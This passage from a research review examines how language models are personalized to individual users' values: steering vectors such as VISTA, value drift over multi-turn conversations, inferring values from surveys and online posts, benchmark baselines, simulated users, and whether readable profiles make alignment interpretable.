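Human readers noticed a smaller effect than one might expect from these correlations. In one study, 51 people used a six-point scale to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised their ratings of the target values by 0.19 points. In another, 52 people rated the logic of Llama's answers less critically than GPT-4o did. They gave answers produced with adapters and selected values an average of 3.88. Neither study tested whether people preferred the answers written for them.

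### Whose values are harder to express

Personalization worked least well for people whose top-ranked values were self-enhancement values, such as achievement or dominance (power over other people). Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because the models' training favours caring and cautious answers, which conflict with advice based on ambition.

These users also started with a lower correlation. On Qwen, the correlation for people who put dominance first was −0.04 without personalization, 0.17 with the whole profile and 0.52 with adapters and selected values. For those who put concern for all people first, it was 0.17, 0.52 and 0.68. The whole profile helped the dominance group much less, but adapters with selected values, the strongest method, helped both groups by similar amounts. With that method, people who put achievement first had the lowest correlation of any group, at 0.47. A company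 that reported only the average across its users would miss these differences.

### VISTA: a steering vector for each person

Each steering vector described so far represents a named value. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a single vector for each person from that person's survey answers.

An encoder reads the statements the person has chosen, such as "religion is important in my life", and produces a probability distribution over 32 latent numbers. This is variational preference learning with survey answers instead of choices between chatbot replies. Encoders of this kind sometimes learn to ignore the individual and predict what most people would say. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues pair each person in the training data with an invented person whose answers to two-sided questions are reversed, and train the encoder to give the pair opposite latent numbers. For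 a new person, the program also adjusts the encoder's estimate in 100 small steps to fit their answers better.

A hypernetwork, a network that produces settings for another network, then converts the 32 numbers into a steering vector. The program scales this vector to length 1 and adds it to the activations at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. During training, the steered model answers multiple-choice survey questions, and the program adjusts the hypernetwork to make each person's answers more probable, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. For free text, another hypernetwork produces 16 embeddings that go in front of the request, much as Persona-Plug's vector does.

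VISTA uses the same latent numbers to decide what to ask. The expected information gain in the previous section counts everything an answer reveals about the user. Xu and colleagues instead measure what the answer reveals about the other answers that the system will have to predict:

gain = H(target answer) − Σₐ P(a) H(target answer after a)

For the two types of novelist, a choice between the candid and the comforting answer gives 0.47 bits of information about the user's type but only 0.26 bits about the next such choice, because even a user of known type doesn't always choose the same way. A question with no bearing on the target answers scores zero, even if it reveals a lot about the person. The system estimates these gains from 64 random samples of the latent numbers, asks the question with the largest estimated gain and updates the distribution. It stops when the largest remaining gain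 falls below a set fraction of the first gain.

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. It stopped after an average of 8.1 questions out of 131 and kept 94 per cent of the accuracy gained by using a person's full history. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places everyone on a single scale, kept at most 42 per cent. But VISTA was only 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the questionnaire, which implies that even the full history adds only about three points. VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and general beliefs about the world, where it asked a quarter of the available questions and kept 62 per cent of the gain.

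### How much of the profile reaches the answer

To see what the steering did, Xu and colleagues found the direction in which people's vectors varied most. On the World Values Survey, it separated religious and traditional answers from more secular ones. On PrimeX, it separated people who see the world as safe from those who see it as dangerous. They then estimated each person's position along this direction twice, once from answers the system had not seen and once from the steered model's predictions. The correlation between the two positions was 0.73 on the World Values Survey and 0.59 on PrimeX. The unsteered model's predictions put everyone in the same place.

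Squaring the correlations shows that the model's placements account for about half the variation in people's positions on the first survey and a third on the second. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the model moved far enough. If three people stood at −2, 0 and 2 and the steered model placed them at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the correlation would still be 1.

Accuracy on individual questions is a stricter test. Xu and colleagues compared the results of steering the model with a person's own vector, an average person's vector, and somebody else's vector. They also tried putting all the person's known answers in the prompt. The third dataset, Food2D, consists of simulated diners whose choices are so inconsistent that even perfect knowledge of their tastes would give only 66 per cent accuracy.

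| Dataset | Own vector (%) | Average vector (%) | Another person's vector (%) | Answers in prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| PrimeX | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Food2D | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 |

Steering matched or beat the prompt on all three. On the World Values Survey, however, the language model's answers reflected little of the system's information about each person. VISTA's value model, the part that infers values, can predict survey answers by itself. It was right 78.9 per cent of the time with information about the person and 72.7 per cent without it. Even with a profile of each person, the steered language model was less accurate than the value model was without one. Information about the person added 6.2 points to the value model's accuracy but only 1.6 to the language model's.

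PrimeX and Food2D showed little of this loss. A plausible reason for the larger loss on the World Values Survey is that its test covers 226 statements on subjects from religion to economics, and a single small push may not correct the language model's errors on all of them. A developer who checked only the inferred profile would have thought the system much better than it was.

### When a profile should stay out of the answer

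A model can also use a profile too much. In another test, Llama wrote short opinions on the topics in PrimeX as if it were the respondent. When Xu and colleagues described the respondent's general beliefs in the prompt, Llama recited them regardless of topic in 77.6 per cent of its texts, writing for example that everything happens for a reason. With VISTA's embeddings, it did so in 0.9 per cent.

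Personalization also makes some correct answers wrong. On the multiple-choice questions in PrimeX, people gave an unusual answer 38 per cent of the time, and VISTA raised accuracy on these by 11.2 points. It lowered accuracy on the other 62 per cent by 3.7 points. Weighted by these shares, the net gain is about 2 points. Putting the person's answers in the prompt raised accuracy on the unusual answers by 15.4 points and lowered it on the rest by 7.8, for a net gain of about 1 point. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to detect when steering is likely to do harm and avoid steering in those cases.

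Most requests don't call for a values profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. They call this estimate conservative, since conflicts can emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of request. Still, when relevant cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If a relevance check wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the remaining messages, it would apply the profile to about 200 requests that didn't need it, compared with 23 that did.

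### Do people prefer the steered answers?

In an early experiment in steering a model towards individuals, people said which answers they preferred. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, used questionnaires in which 307,313 people had described their own personality. Their method changes the output of some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words each word draws on. For each head, a simple classifier predicts from the activations whether the model is agreeing or disagreeing with a statement from the person's questionnaire. The method then shifts the activations of the heads where the classifier is most accurate, and searches for the shift that best reproduces the person's answers. It stores only about 1,000 numbers for each person.

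With this method, Llama-3-8B's predictions of a person's questionnaire answers were off by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.19 when the known answers were just included in its prompt. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also reached 0.88 with the known answers in its prompt.

For the human test, each evaluator completed a ten-minute questionnaire, and Zhu and colleagues steered Llama-3-70B to match the results. The evaluators then compared answers to 300 general prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the matched assistant's answer in 38 per cent of comparisons, preferred the other answer in 31 per cent and called the remaining 31 per cent ties.

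The meaning of this margin depends on the comparator. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a win over a "misaligned" assistant, which they had steered with the evaluator's answers reversed, but their chart's caption lists the comparator as the original, unsteered Llama-3-70B. If the caption is right, personalization beat the unsteered model by seven points. That is 114 wins to 93 if each prompt was judged once, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the comparator was the reversed assistant, the result is weaker still, because people chose an assistant fitted to the opposite of their personality almost as often as one fitted to their own.

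The study is also about personality traits rather than values, although Zhu and colleagues call the matched assistant "value-aligned".

### What happens over several turns

A model may follow a profile in one answer but abandon it later in the conversation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked value steering over ten-turn conversations, using two pairs of conflicting values, self-direction against security and universalism against power. Another language model played the user and pushed towards one value in the pair, while the assistant was steered towards the same value or its opposite.

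Liscio and colleagues compared a fixed instruction in the prompt with an adaptive version, in which a second model checks each answer and adds a reminder if the assistant has drifted. They also compared ordinary activation steering with a version that pushes less when the activations already point the right way:

α′ = α σ(−h · v)

The push is 0.5α when h · v is 0, 0.12α when h · v is 2, and 0.88α when it is −2.

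To measure the results, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a model's activations to estimate which values a text expresses. After each turn, they subtracted one value's standardized score from the other's. The probe is only moderately accurate on labelled texts, and nobody checked it against human judgments of these conversations.

Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the answers in 39 of 48 comparisons followed, on average, whichever of the two matched this leaning.

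Some effects faded quickly, which the averages do not show. In one condition, a prompt told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. The score in favour of self-direction was 2.10 after the first answer, but from the second turn on it stayed between 0.1 and 0.4. A test of the first answer alone would have counted this as a clear success. The score declined more slowly in Llama-3.1-70B, from 1.13 to 0.40, and held steady in Llama-3.1-8B.

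If a system has inferred a user's values correctly, the steering and the user will usually favour the same values, but the effect of steering can still reverse. When both the prompt and the user favoured power, Llama-3.1-8B's answers shifted towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh they favoured universalism again. With adaptive reminders, they continued to favour power. For self-direction and security, the reminders worked no better than the fixed prompt.

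If the profile is wrong, some fading may be welcome. Suppose the system has classed user 2 as someone who wants candour, but she keeps asking for encouragement. An assistant that gradually follows her requests instead of the profile corrects the system's mistake.

Activation steering reverted less but sometimes ruined the text. With ordinary steering towards universalism, Llama-3.1-8B repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and a judge model's coherence rating of its answers fell from about 93 to below 25 out of 100. Qwen failed in the same way when steered towards security. The gentler version reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. A user would notice this failure at once, but may not notice when a prompt stops making the assistant follow his profile, because the answers remain fluent.

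## How accurately models infer one person's values

A model can follow a user's profile and still serve the user badly if the profile is wrong. Researchers check inferred values by hiding some of a person's answers and testing whether a system predicts them, by asking the person whether the inferred values are theirs, or by asking which responses the person prefers when a chatbot uses the profile.

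A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose it infers that Ruth, the library user from the section on written profiles, distrusts authority. This description may predict most of her opinions about the city council, but she would reject it if she trusts judges and doctors and just thinks this council is incompetent. She might accept the description "cares about public services" but still get worse answers because of it, if the chatbot brings up public services when she asks for a soup recipe.

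Each test also needs a baseline. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, and 107 of them put self-transcendence (other people's welfare) above self-enhancement (their own success). A system that guessed this for everyone would have been right 88 per cent of the time without any data about them. Only 42 put openness to change above conservation, so guessing the reverse for everyone would have been right about 65 per cent of the time.

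People can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined PRISM conversations about values and controversial subjects, and used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their choices. In 11.4 per cent of the comments, people explicitly mentioned agreement with their values, while most reasons concerned general quality. Values can influence people who don't mention them, so they may have affected a larger share of the choices.

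Some studies run none of the three tests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aimed only to make answers express the priorities in a user's questionnaire, not to predict users' choices.

### Predicting survey answers

The IndieValueCatalog dataset, built from World Values Survey answers, tests how well a model can predict one person's answers. The model reads up to 200 statements that the person chose, such as "I don't believe in life after death". It then predicts which statement the same person chose for each of 39 other questions. The researchers tested models on 800 people, using three different sets of 39 questions. One version of the task combines similar answers, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", into broader statements, while the other requires the model to pick the exact answer.

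| Method | Broad answers correct (%) | Exact answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer in the whole survey | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 200 statements | 54.3 | 38.0 |
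| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the survey | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone was more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions from 200 statements about each person. On the broad answers, it also beat the nine other untrained models in the study, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close with 64.7 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the simple method uses thousands of other people's answers to the same question, which a chatbot would not have for a new request.

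The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the broad answers from 37 to 73 per cent for religious values and from 54 to 72 per cent for trust in other people and institutions. They made almost no difference for happiness (80 per cent without them, 79 with them) or economic values (58 per cent either way). Answers about religion tend to be correlated, so a few of a person's answers reveal a lot about the rest.

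The models date from 2024 or slightly earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do. In the 2026 test of VISTA's value model, information about the person again contributed little to a high score, raising accuracy by only about six points.

### What demographics and training add

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* concludes that demographic information alone can't capture a person's values. The results only partly support this. With only demographic statements, GPT-4o got 60.3 per cent of the broad answers right, almost the same as with 50 statements about the person's values (60.6 per cent). On the exact answers, demographics worked better than 200 value statements. Adding demographics to the value statements helped the smaller GPT-4o mini but brought no significant gain for GPT-4o, so the two probably contain much of the same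 information.

Training made a much larger difference. Llama-3.1-8B gained 20 points on the broad answers and 23 on the exact ones, easily overtaking GPT-4o. But it beat copying answers from the most similar people by only about one point. When the researchers limited the copying method to 1,600 people, its average over both versions of the task fell to 62.4 per cent, compared with 67.7 for the trained model. They take this as evidence that language models learn efficiently from few people. However, the model trained on 1,600 examples for each of 253 questions, about 405,000 in total. If the researchers drew a new sample of people for each question, the model learned from far more than 1,600 people.

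### Accuracy for different groups

An average can hide large differences between groups, so the study also calculates an inequity index:

index = (1/13) Σₖ SD(accuracy for each group in dimension k)

SD is the standard deviation, and the 13 dimensions include income and continent. If a model's accuracy were 60 per cent for people with low incomes, 64 for those with middle incomes and 68 for those with high incomes, the standard deviation for income would be 3.3. A lower index means more equal accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B and one version of GPT-4o both answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but Llama-3.1-70B had an index of 1.94 and GPT-4o had one of 2.87. Training lowered the index of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.97 to 2.22. Its accuracy rose by 18 points for South Americans, whom it had predicted worst, and by 12.5 points for people in Oceania, whom it had predicted best.

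The index can't be used to tell whether a model treats a group unfairly or the group is harder to predict. All the Oceania respondents live in New Zealand, and their answers are less varied than those from other continents, so even a simple guess should do well there. Comparing the model's accuracy for each group with the accuracy of always guessing that group's most common answers would separate these explanations better. A model that was equally bad for everyone would also get a perfect index of zero.

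### Backstories

A list of 200 survey answers is hard for a model to combine into a picture of a person, so *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite the answers as a backstory addressed to "you". The model then predicts the person's answer to a new question in three separate prompts, one focused on beliefs and reasoning, one on emotions and values, and one on habits and circumstances. In a final prompt, it weighs the three analyses and chooses an answer. The method is also called SimVBG.

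Du and colleagues used data from 100 World Values Survey respondents, with 232 of each person's answers as the profile and the rest of that person's answers as the test. Random guessing would have been right 19.4 per cent of the time.

| Model | All 232 answers in prompt (%) | Three most relevant answers (%) | Backstory method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8 | 40.4 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.5 | 33.7 | 41.9 |
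| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.9 | 25.2 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.7 | 46.5 | 50.4 |

The backstory method always did best, but its lead over retrieving three answers ranged from 16 points with Qwen to 4 with DeepSeek, the strongest model. The story may not explain much of this lead. When Du and colleagues removed only the story, DeepSeek's average error rose from 0.244 to 0.256, but when they kept the story and removed the three analyses, it rose to 0.321. The study doesn't report how well predicting the most common answer to each question would have done, a baseline that IndieValueCatalog shows is hard to beat. Some test questions were about demographics rather than values.

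Du and colleagues warn that a model may invent or distort details when it writes a backstory. A test of accuracy on survey questions would reveal such an error only if the error changed an answer.

### Value conflicts in a person's own writing

What people write online is messier than survey answers. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, studied a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and others judge whether they behaved acceptably. In one dispute, a man asked his girlfriend to stay out of the apartment during poker night.

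SOLAR uses a language model to identify which values conflict in each dispute and which ones a commenter favoured. It then sorts similar values into 111 groups. To predict someone's verdict on a new dispute, it gives GPT-4o five of their past comments on disputes with similar value conflicts, even if the topics differ. This method fits Schwartz's view that trade-offs among values guide action. One commenter favoured "boundary awareness and respect" over "social dynamics and cultural expectations" in 90 per cent of the disputes where the two values conflicted, and another did so in 45 per cent.

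Lee and Goldwasser scored predictions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to both verdicts so that a system can't do well just by predicting the more common one. A perfect score is 100. They called a dispute controversial if fewer than 70 per cent of commenters agreed on the verdict.

| Past comments given to GPT-4o | All disputes | Controversial disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
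| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| On similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| On similar situations, with both verdicts included | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| On situations with similar Schwartz values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| On situations with similar value conflicts (SOLAR) | 78.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 with no relevant information about the person, probably because people agree about many of the disputes. SOLAR added only about six points. It helped more with controversial disputes, but on those RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored 60.0 after training on each person's past verdicts, without identifying any values. Schwartz's ten values worked less well than more specific values, perhaps because they are too broad to distinguish one family argument from another.

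The study covered the forum's eight most active commenters, each with at least 1,782 recorded verdicts, so it provides little evidence about people who have written less. Lee and Goldwasser acknowledge that the best check would be to ask the commenters whether the inferred values were theirs, but they leave this for future work, so the evidence is only about prediction.

### When people only hint at what they want

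Most people don't tell a chatbot what they value in so many words. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested how much this matters with RealPref, a benchmark of 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. It expresses each of a user's original preferences in four ways:

- a plain statement in a single message
- an explicit mention during a conversation about something else
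- a hint, such as a rhetorical question or a metaphor
- experiences described over several conversations, from which the model has to work out the preference

Someone who dislikes crowded gyms might say so directly, or complain about a queue one week and mention a pleasant run alone the next. The model later answers a request where this preference matters, and Claude Sonnet 4 rates the answer.

The ratings fell as the preferences became less direct, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models changed less because they made little use of the preferences in the first place. Performance also fell as unrelated conversation lengthened the history from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same total length, performance was worse when more of the unrelated text came after the user's hints.

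Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences helped, which suggests that they often recognized a preference but didn't apply it without prompting. The earlier benchmark of hidden preferences found a similar gap between discovering a preference and following it. The models also did worse when they had to generalize, for example from a liking for cruelty-free cosmetics to a choice of cleaning products. Values are supposed to help with this kind of inference.

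RealPref is only indirect evidence about values, however. Guo and colleagues required the original preferences to be "value-free", so the benchmark apparently concerns tastes more than moral priorities. Models also did well on its multiple-choice questions, but possibly by spotting the option that differed from the others, which would inflate their accuracy. For example, if a user dislikes seafood and three of the four suggested restaurants serve it, a model can pick the fourth without knowing anything about the user.

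### Who gains from personalization

Personalization can help only if people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight ways of predicting which of two answers a user would choose, mostly with reward models based on Llama-2-7B. It used three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons on which at least one user disagreed (%) | How often each user agreed with the majority (%) |
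|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100 | 51–59 |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87 | 33–93 |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49 | 81–87 |

On the Reddit summaries, every method except retrieval performed about equally well, including an ordinary reward model that treated all users alike. The majority's choice matched each annotator's at least 81 per cent of the time. If annotators would repeat only 90 per cent of their own choices on another day, a personalized model could improve on the majority's choice by at most nine percentage points. Personalization helped much more on the simulated datasets. P-RLHF's user embeddings performed best, beating a separate reward model for each user by up to 6 per cent. Retrieval did little better than guessing, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the small language model they used.

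Users with unusual preferences have the most to gain from personalization. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time, so choosing the opposite of the majority's answer would have been right twice as often as choosing the majority's answer. The shared reward model failed to preserve this user's preferences. A separate model preserved them, but P-RLHF did so only partly, although it had the best average performance.

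New users are also difficult to model because they have few recorded choices. Dong and colleagues gave each system 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new simulated user. Group preference optimization, which trains a small network on many users to predict someone's choices from a few examples, performed nearly as well as a reward model trained on about 100,000 of that user's comparisons. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was barely better than not personalizing, perhaps because there were so few known users that even the most similar one was not very similar.

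Personalization can also damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on one user's choices. On the simulated datasets, it became better at predicting the user's choices, but its score on a standard test of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 per cent. Little changed with the Reddit data. The experiment tested reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and select answers, so a chatbot could acquire the same faults. It doesn't show whether adding a written profile to a prompt does similar damage.

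### Does a person have one profile?

All these methods assume that a person has a single set of values. But people behave differently with different people, and a woman who argues with her colleagues may defer to her mother. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested whether the values people express also differ between relationships.

Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model read each conversation and rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 5, or recorded that there was no evidence. The program then calculated a weighted average for each relationship. The weight of a rating was

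w = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100

Insight is the language model's estimate of how much the whole conversation reveals about the person's values, and confidence is how clearly the conversation shows a particular value. A discussion of a job offer with an insight score of 90 and a confidence score of 80 would get a weight of 0.74, while a message about running late with scores of 0 and 20 would get 0.04.

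Koo and colleagues then held back some conversations and tried to identify the relationship in each from the values alone. They were right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent for guessing. The values people express therefore vary with the relationship, but overlap a great deal between relationships.

Before seeing any results, participants answered up to ten questions about whether they showed more of a value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, their responses matched the system's inferences 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Few studies compare inferred values with people's own accounts in this way. However, the questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each participant, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower.

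Asking beforehand was important because seeing the results changed some people's opinions. One participant found that some profiles contradicted his earlier answers, but he read the system's explanations and decided he couldn't dispute them. He may have learned something about himself, or the explanations may just have been persuasive. Others found clear mistakes, such as a low universalism score based on a joke the model had taken literally.

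The differences don't prove that people hold different values in different relationships. One participant expressed more power and less benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. His role as leader called for giving instructions, regardless of what he valued most. Another participant said he valued achievement far more than his messages showed. Koo and colleagues therefore don't treat these profiles as estimates of a single underlying profile.

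The distinction matters for a chatbot because its record of a user also comes from one relationship. If someone uses it mainly for work, it may learn how ambitious she is at the office but nothing about what she wants from family life. If she scores 4.5 for self-direction with colleagues and 2.5 with her mother, the average of 3.5 describes neither relationship. Separate profiles would describe each setting better, but each would rest on less evidence.

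### Simulated users and model judges

RealPref, two of Dong and colleagues' three datasets, and many of the experiments in earlier sections rely on simulated users. Simulation is useful because researchers know exactly what each user wants. If a system can't learn a stable preference that a simulated user expresses several times, it will probably struggle with a real person too.

Success with simulated users is less informative than success with real people. Their choices are often perfectly consistent, unlike those of real people, so the same system would predict real people less accurately. Simulated users may also be more stereotypical. When a language model invents a person's tastes from a short description of their background, another language model may be able to guess them from the same description.

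Model judges also introduce errors. Suppose users would prefer the personalized answer 70 per cent of the time, and a judge correctly identifies the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time, regardless of which answer that is. The measured win rate would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Random errors like these make personalization look less useful than it is, but a systematic bias can make it look more useful. One of RealPref's three ratings rewards answers that mention the preference they are based on. An assistant that left seafood off a menu without comment could score lower than one that announced it had remembered the user's dislike of seafood, although many people would prefer the assistant that didn't comment.

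Researchers could run all three tests on the same real people. Participants would describe their values before seeing their profile, answer questions while the system tried to predict their answers, and choose between responses without knowing how each was written. Some of those responses should be based on another participant's profile. If people liked these as much as the responses based on their own, the system would be writing better responses in general without having learned anything useful about the individual.

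## Whether explicit inference makes alignment interpretable

When a reward model scores answer A two points above answer B for user 1, the score doesn't show whether that is because A is honest or because it is short. A developer who wants to know why the chatbot criticized user 1's novel so harshly can trace the criticism to the score but no further.

Supporters of explicit inference would split the system into one part that reads the user's history and writes a profile, and another that reads the profile and writes the answer. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) argues for this design on the grounds that people can read a description in words and reuse it with other models, whereas vectors are opaque. Chen and colleagues, who developed POPI, also argue that putting a user's raw data in the prompt is inefficient and provides only limited personalization.

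The division should help developers tell which part to repair when a response goes wrong. Suppose user 1 complains that the chatbot was too gentle. If his profile reads "prefers encouragement", the system drew the wrong inference, and he can correct it himself by rewriting the sentence. If it reads "wants an honest assessment", the inference was right and the model failed to follow it.

*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek et al., 2025) cites several earlier papers for the view that explicit inference is "crucial for interpretable alignment". They include *Persona-DB* and a 2024 paper by Ryan Liu and colleagues on how rational language models assume people to be (not *Persona-Plug*, which is also "Liu et al. (2024)"). But the Persona-DB experiments didn't test whether anyone could use a profile to find or fix a fault in an assistant.

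### Four requirements

The argument depends on an assumption that we can write down. If h is the user's history, z the profile, x the request and y the answer, the assumption is

P(y | x, z, h) = P(y | x, z)

This means that once the model has the profile, the history has no further effect on the answer. If the assumption fails, the profile is only part of the explanation. Even if the assumption holds, the profile could be wrong or incomprehensible. A profile therefore has to meet four requirements, and the table shows one way user 1's profile could fail each of them.

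| Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| People can understand the profile | It reads "high need for infavoidance" |
| It is accurate | It reads "prefers encouragement" |
| It contains what the answer depends on | It reads "wants candour", but the model softens its answers because his messages sound anxious |
| Editing it changes the answer as expected | He deletes "wants candour" and the answers stay just as blunt |

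One of the systems below uses "infavoidance", a psychologist's term for avoiding failure and embarrassment. Few users could say whether a line containing that term was true of them.

A readable profile is enough to show a user what the system has written about him. A developer who wants to find which part of the system caused a bad answer also has to know whether the profile is accurate and whether anything else affected the answer. A user can correct the system only if editing the profile changes the system's answers as he intended.

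### A profile that reads well

Developers often give the model both a profile and some of the user's past messages, because the messages contain details that a summary omits. Suppose user 1's profile says that he wants candour, and his past messages suggest the same thing. The model chooses between the candid answer A and the comforting answer B with probability

P(A) = σ(a + b)

where a is +1 if the profile asks for candour and −1 if it asks for comfort, and b is +2 if the messages suggest candour and −2 if they suggest comfort.

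| | Messages suggest candour | Messages suggest comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Profile asks for candour | 95% | 27% |
| Profile asks for comfort | 73% | 5% |

User 1 reads his profile and confirms that it is accurate, and he gets a candid answer 95 per cent of the time. Then he has a bad month and changes the profile to ask for comfort. He still gets the candid answer 73 per cent of the time, because the messages have twice as much influence as the profile.

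To discover this, a developer would have to change the profile and the messages separately and compare the effects. Reading the profile, or even asking user 1 about it, would not have been enough. The test of altered profiles in *Value Profiles* changed only the profiles, and used only pairs chosen for their strong contrast.

One remedy is to withhold the messages and show the model only the profile and the current request. This removes the most obvious way for the model to bypass the profile, but the model also loses any useful detail the profile leaves out.

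### Editing a model's inferences

Another remedy is to build the preference model itself from named quantities. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does this to predict people's choices. It starts from the problem that two options usually differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, but the choice fits equally well with preferring names early in the alphabet. People immediately dismiss the second explanation, but nothing in a standard preference model rules it out.

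Language models do have a sense of which explanations are reasonable, so Wojtowicz and colleagues use one to find the names. It reads pairs of options, such as two films, and writes reasons for choosing each. It then condenses the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as humour and emotional depth, and judges which film in a pair has more of each. From these judgments the program gives every film a score on every dimension. Finally, it looks for the direction in the films' embeddings that best reproduces each set of scores. The embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, but the preference model uses only ten named directions:

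lead of A over B = Σₖ θₖ uₖ

Here uₖ is how far A exceeds B on dimension k, and θₖ is how much this person likes that dimension. An invented user, Nadia, has a weight of 1.0 on humour and −0.5 on action. If film A exceeds film B by one point on both, the weighted differences sum to 0.5, and the sigmoid gives her a 62 per cent chance of picking A. She can see that humour counted for film A and action against it. If her weight on action were 0, the chance would rise to 73 per cent.

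In this design the profile can't omit anything the prediction depends on, because its weights are the whole model of the person. The names of the directions are less certain, because a direction labelled "privacy" only approximates the language model's judgments about privacy and may also reflect other things that tend to accompany it in the data.

People edit the inferences drawn from each choice rather than the finished weights. After each choice, the program displays the three inferences best supported by that choice, for instance that Nadia loves action films. One version lets her keep or remove each inference, and the other lets her move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program then averages her responses for each dimension. Suppose it has inferred a liking for action from four choices, with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. If she removes the two strongest because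 she picked those films for their jokes, they count as zero and the average falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If she changes both to −1 instead, it falls to 0.

The final weights fall between these averages and the weights her choices imply. If her choices alone imply a weight of 1 for action, her feedback implies 0, and the choices count three times as much, the result is 0.75. Her correction lowers the weight, but the model still predicts that she likes action.

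Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows how much each feature improved predictions of held-out choices.

| Feature | Compared with | Dilemmas (points) | Films (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences | Named dimensions without feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
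| Re-rating inferences | Named dimensions without feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first ten principal components are a better baseline than random directions, which are easy to beat, though people may not be able to name them. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these components on the dilemmas and about as well on films. In these two domains, using dimensions that people can read did not reduce accuracy compared with using the same number of unreadable ones.

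Keeping or removing inferences did not improve the film predictions, yet participants preferred the profile that included their feedback by 1.07 points on a signed six-point scale. That margin was more than twice the one on the dilemmas, where the same kind of feedback did improve accuracy. Participants may have liked seeing their own corrections reflected in the profile. If so, an editable profile could make a company's users more satisfied without helping the company understand them any better.

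The two measurements don't come from exactly the same models, however. Participants judged profiles that the program produced during the live session, with fixed settings. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures afterwards, with settings chosen to predict choices well. For the dilemmas, those settings nearly always gave the feedback less weight than the fixed settings did.

To predict Nadia's choices, a program should treat her correction as one more piece of evidence, which twenty choices may outweigh. But she probably thinks of it as an instruction. If she says she doesn't want any more action films, she will expect the program to stop offering them, not just to offer slightly fewer. A system could treat feedback as evidence when the user comments on its guesses and as an instruction when she rewrites her own profile.

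Feedback helped less as the program observed more choices. This is a good reason to show inferences early, before a wrong one has affected many answers.

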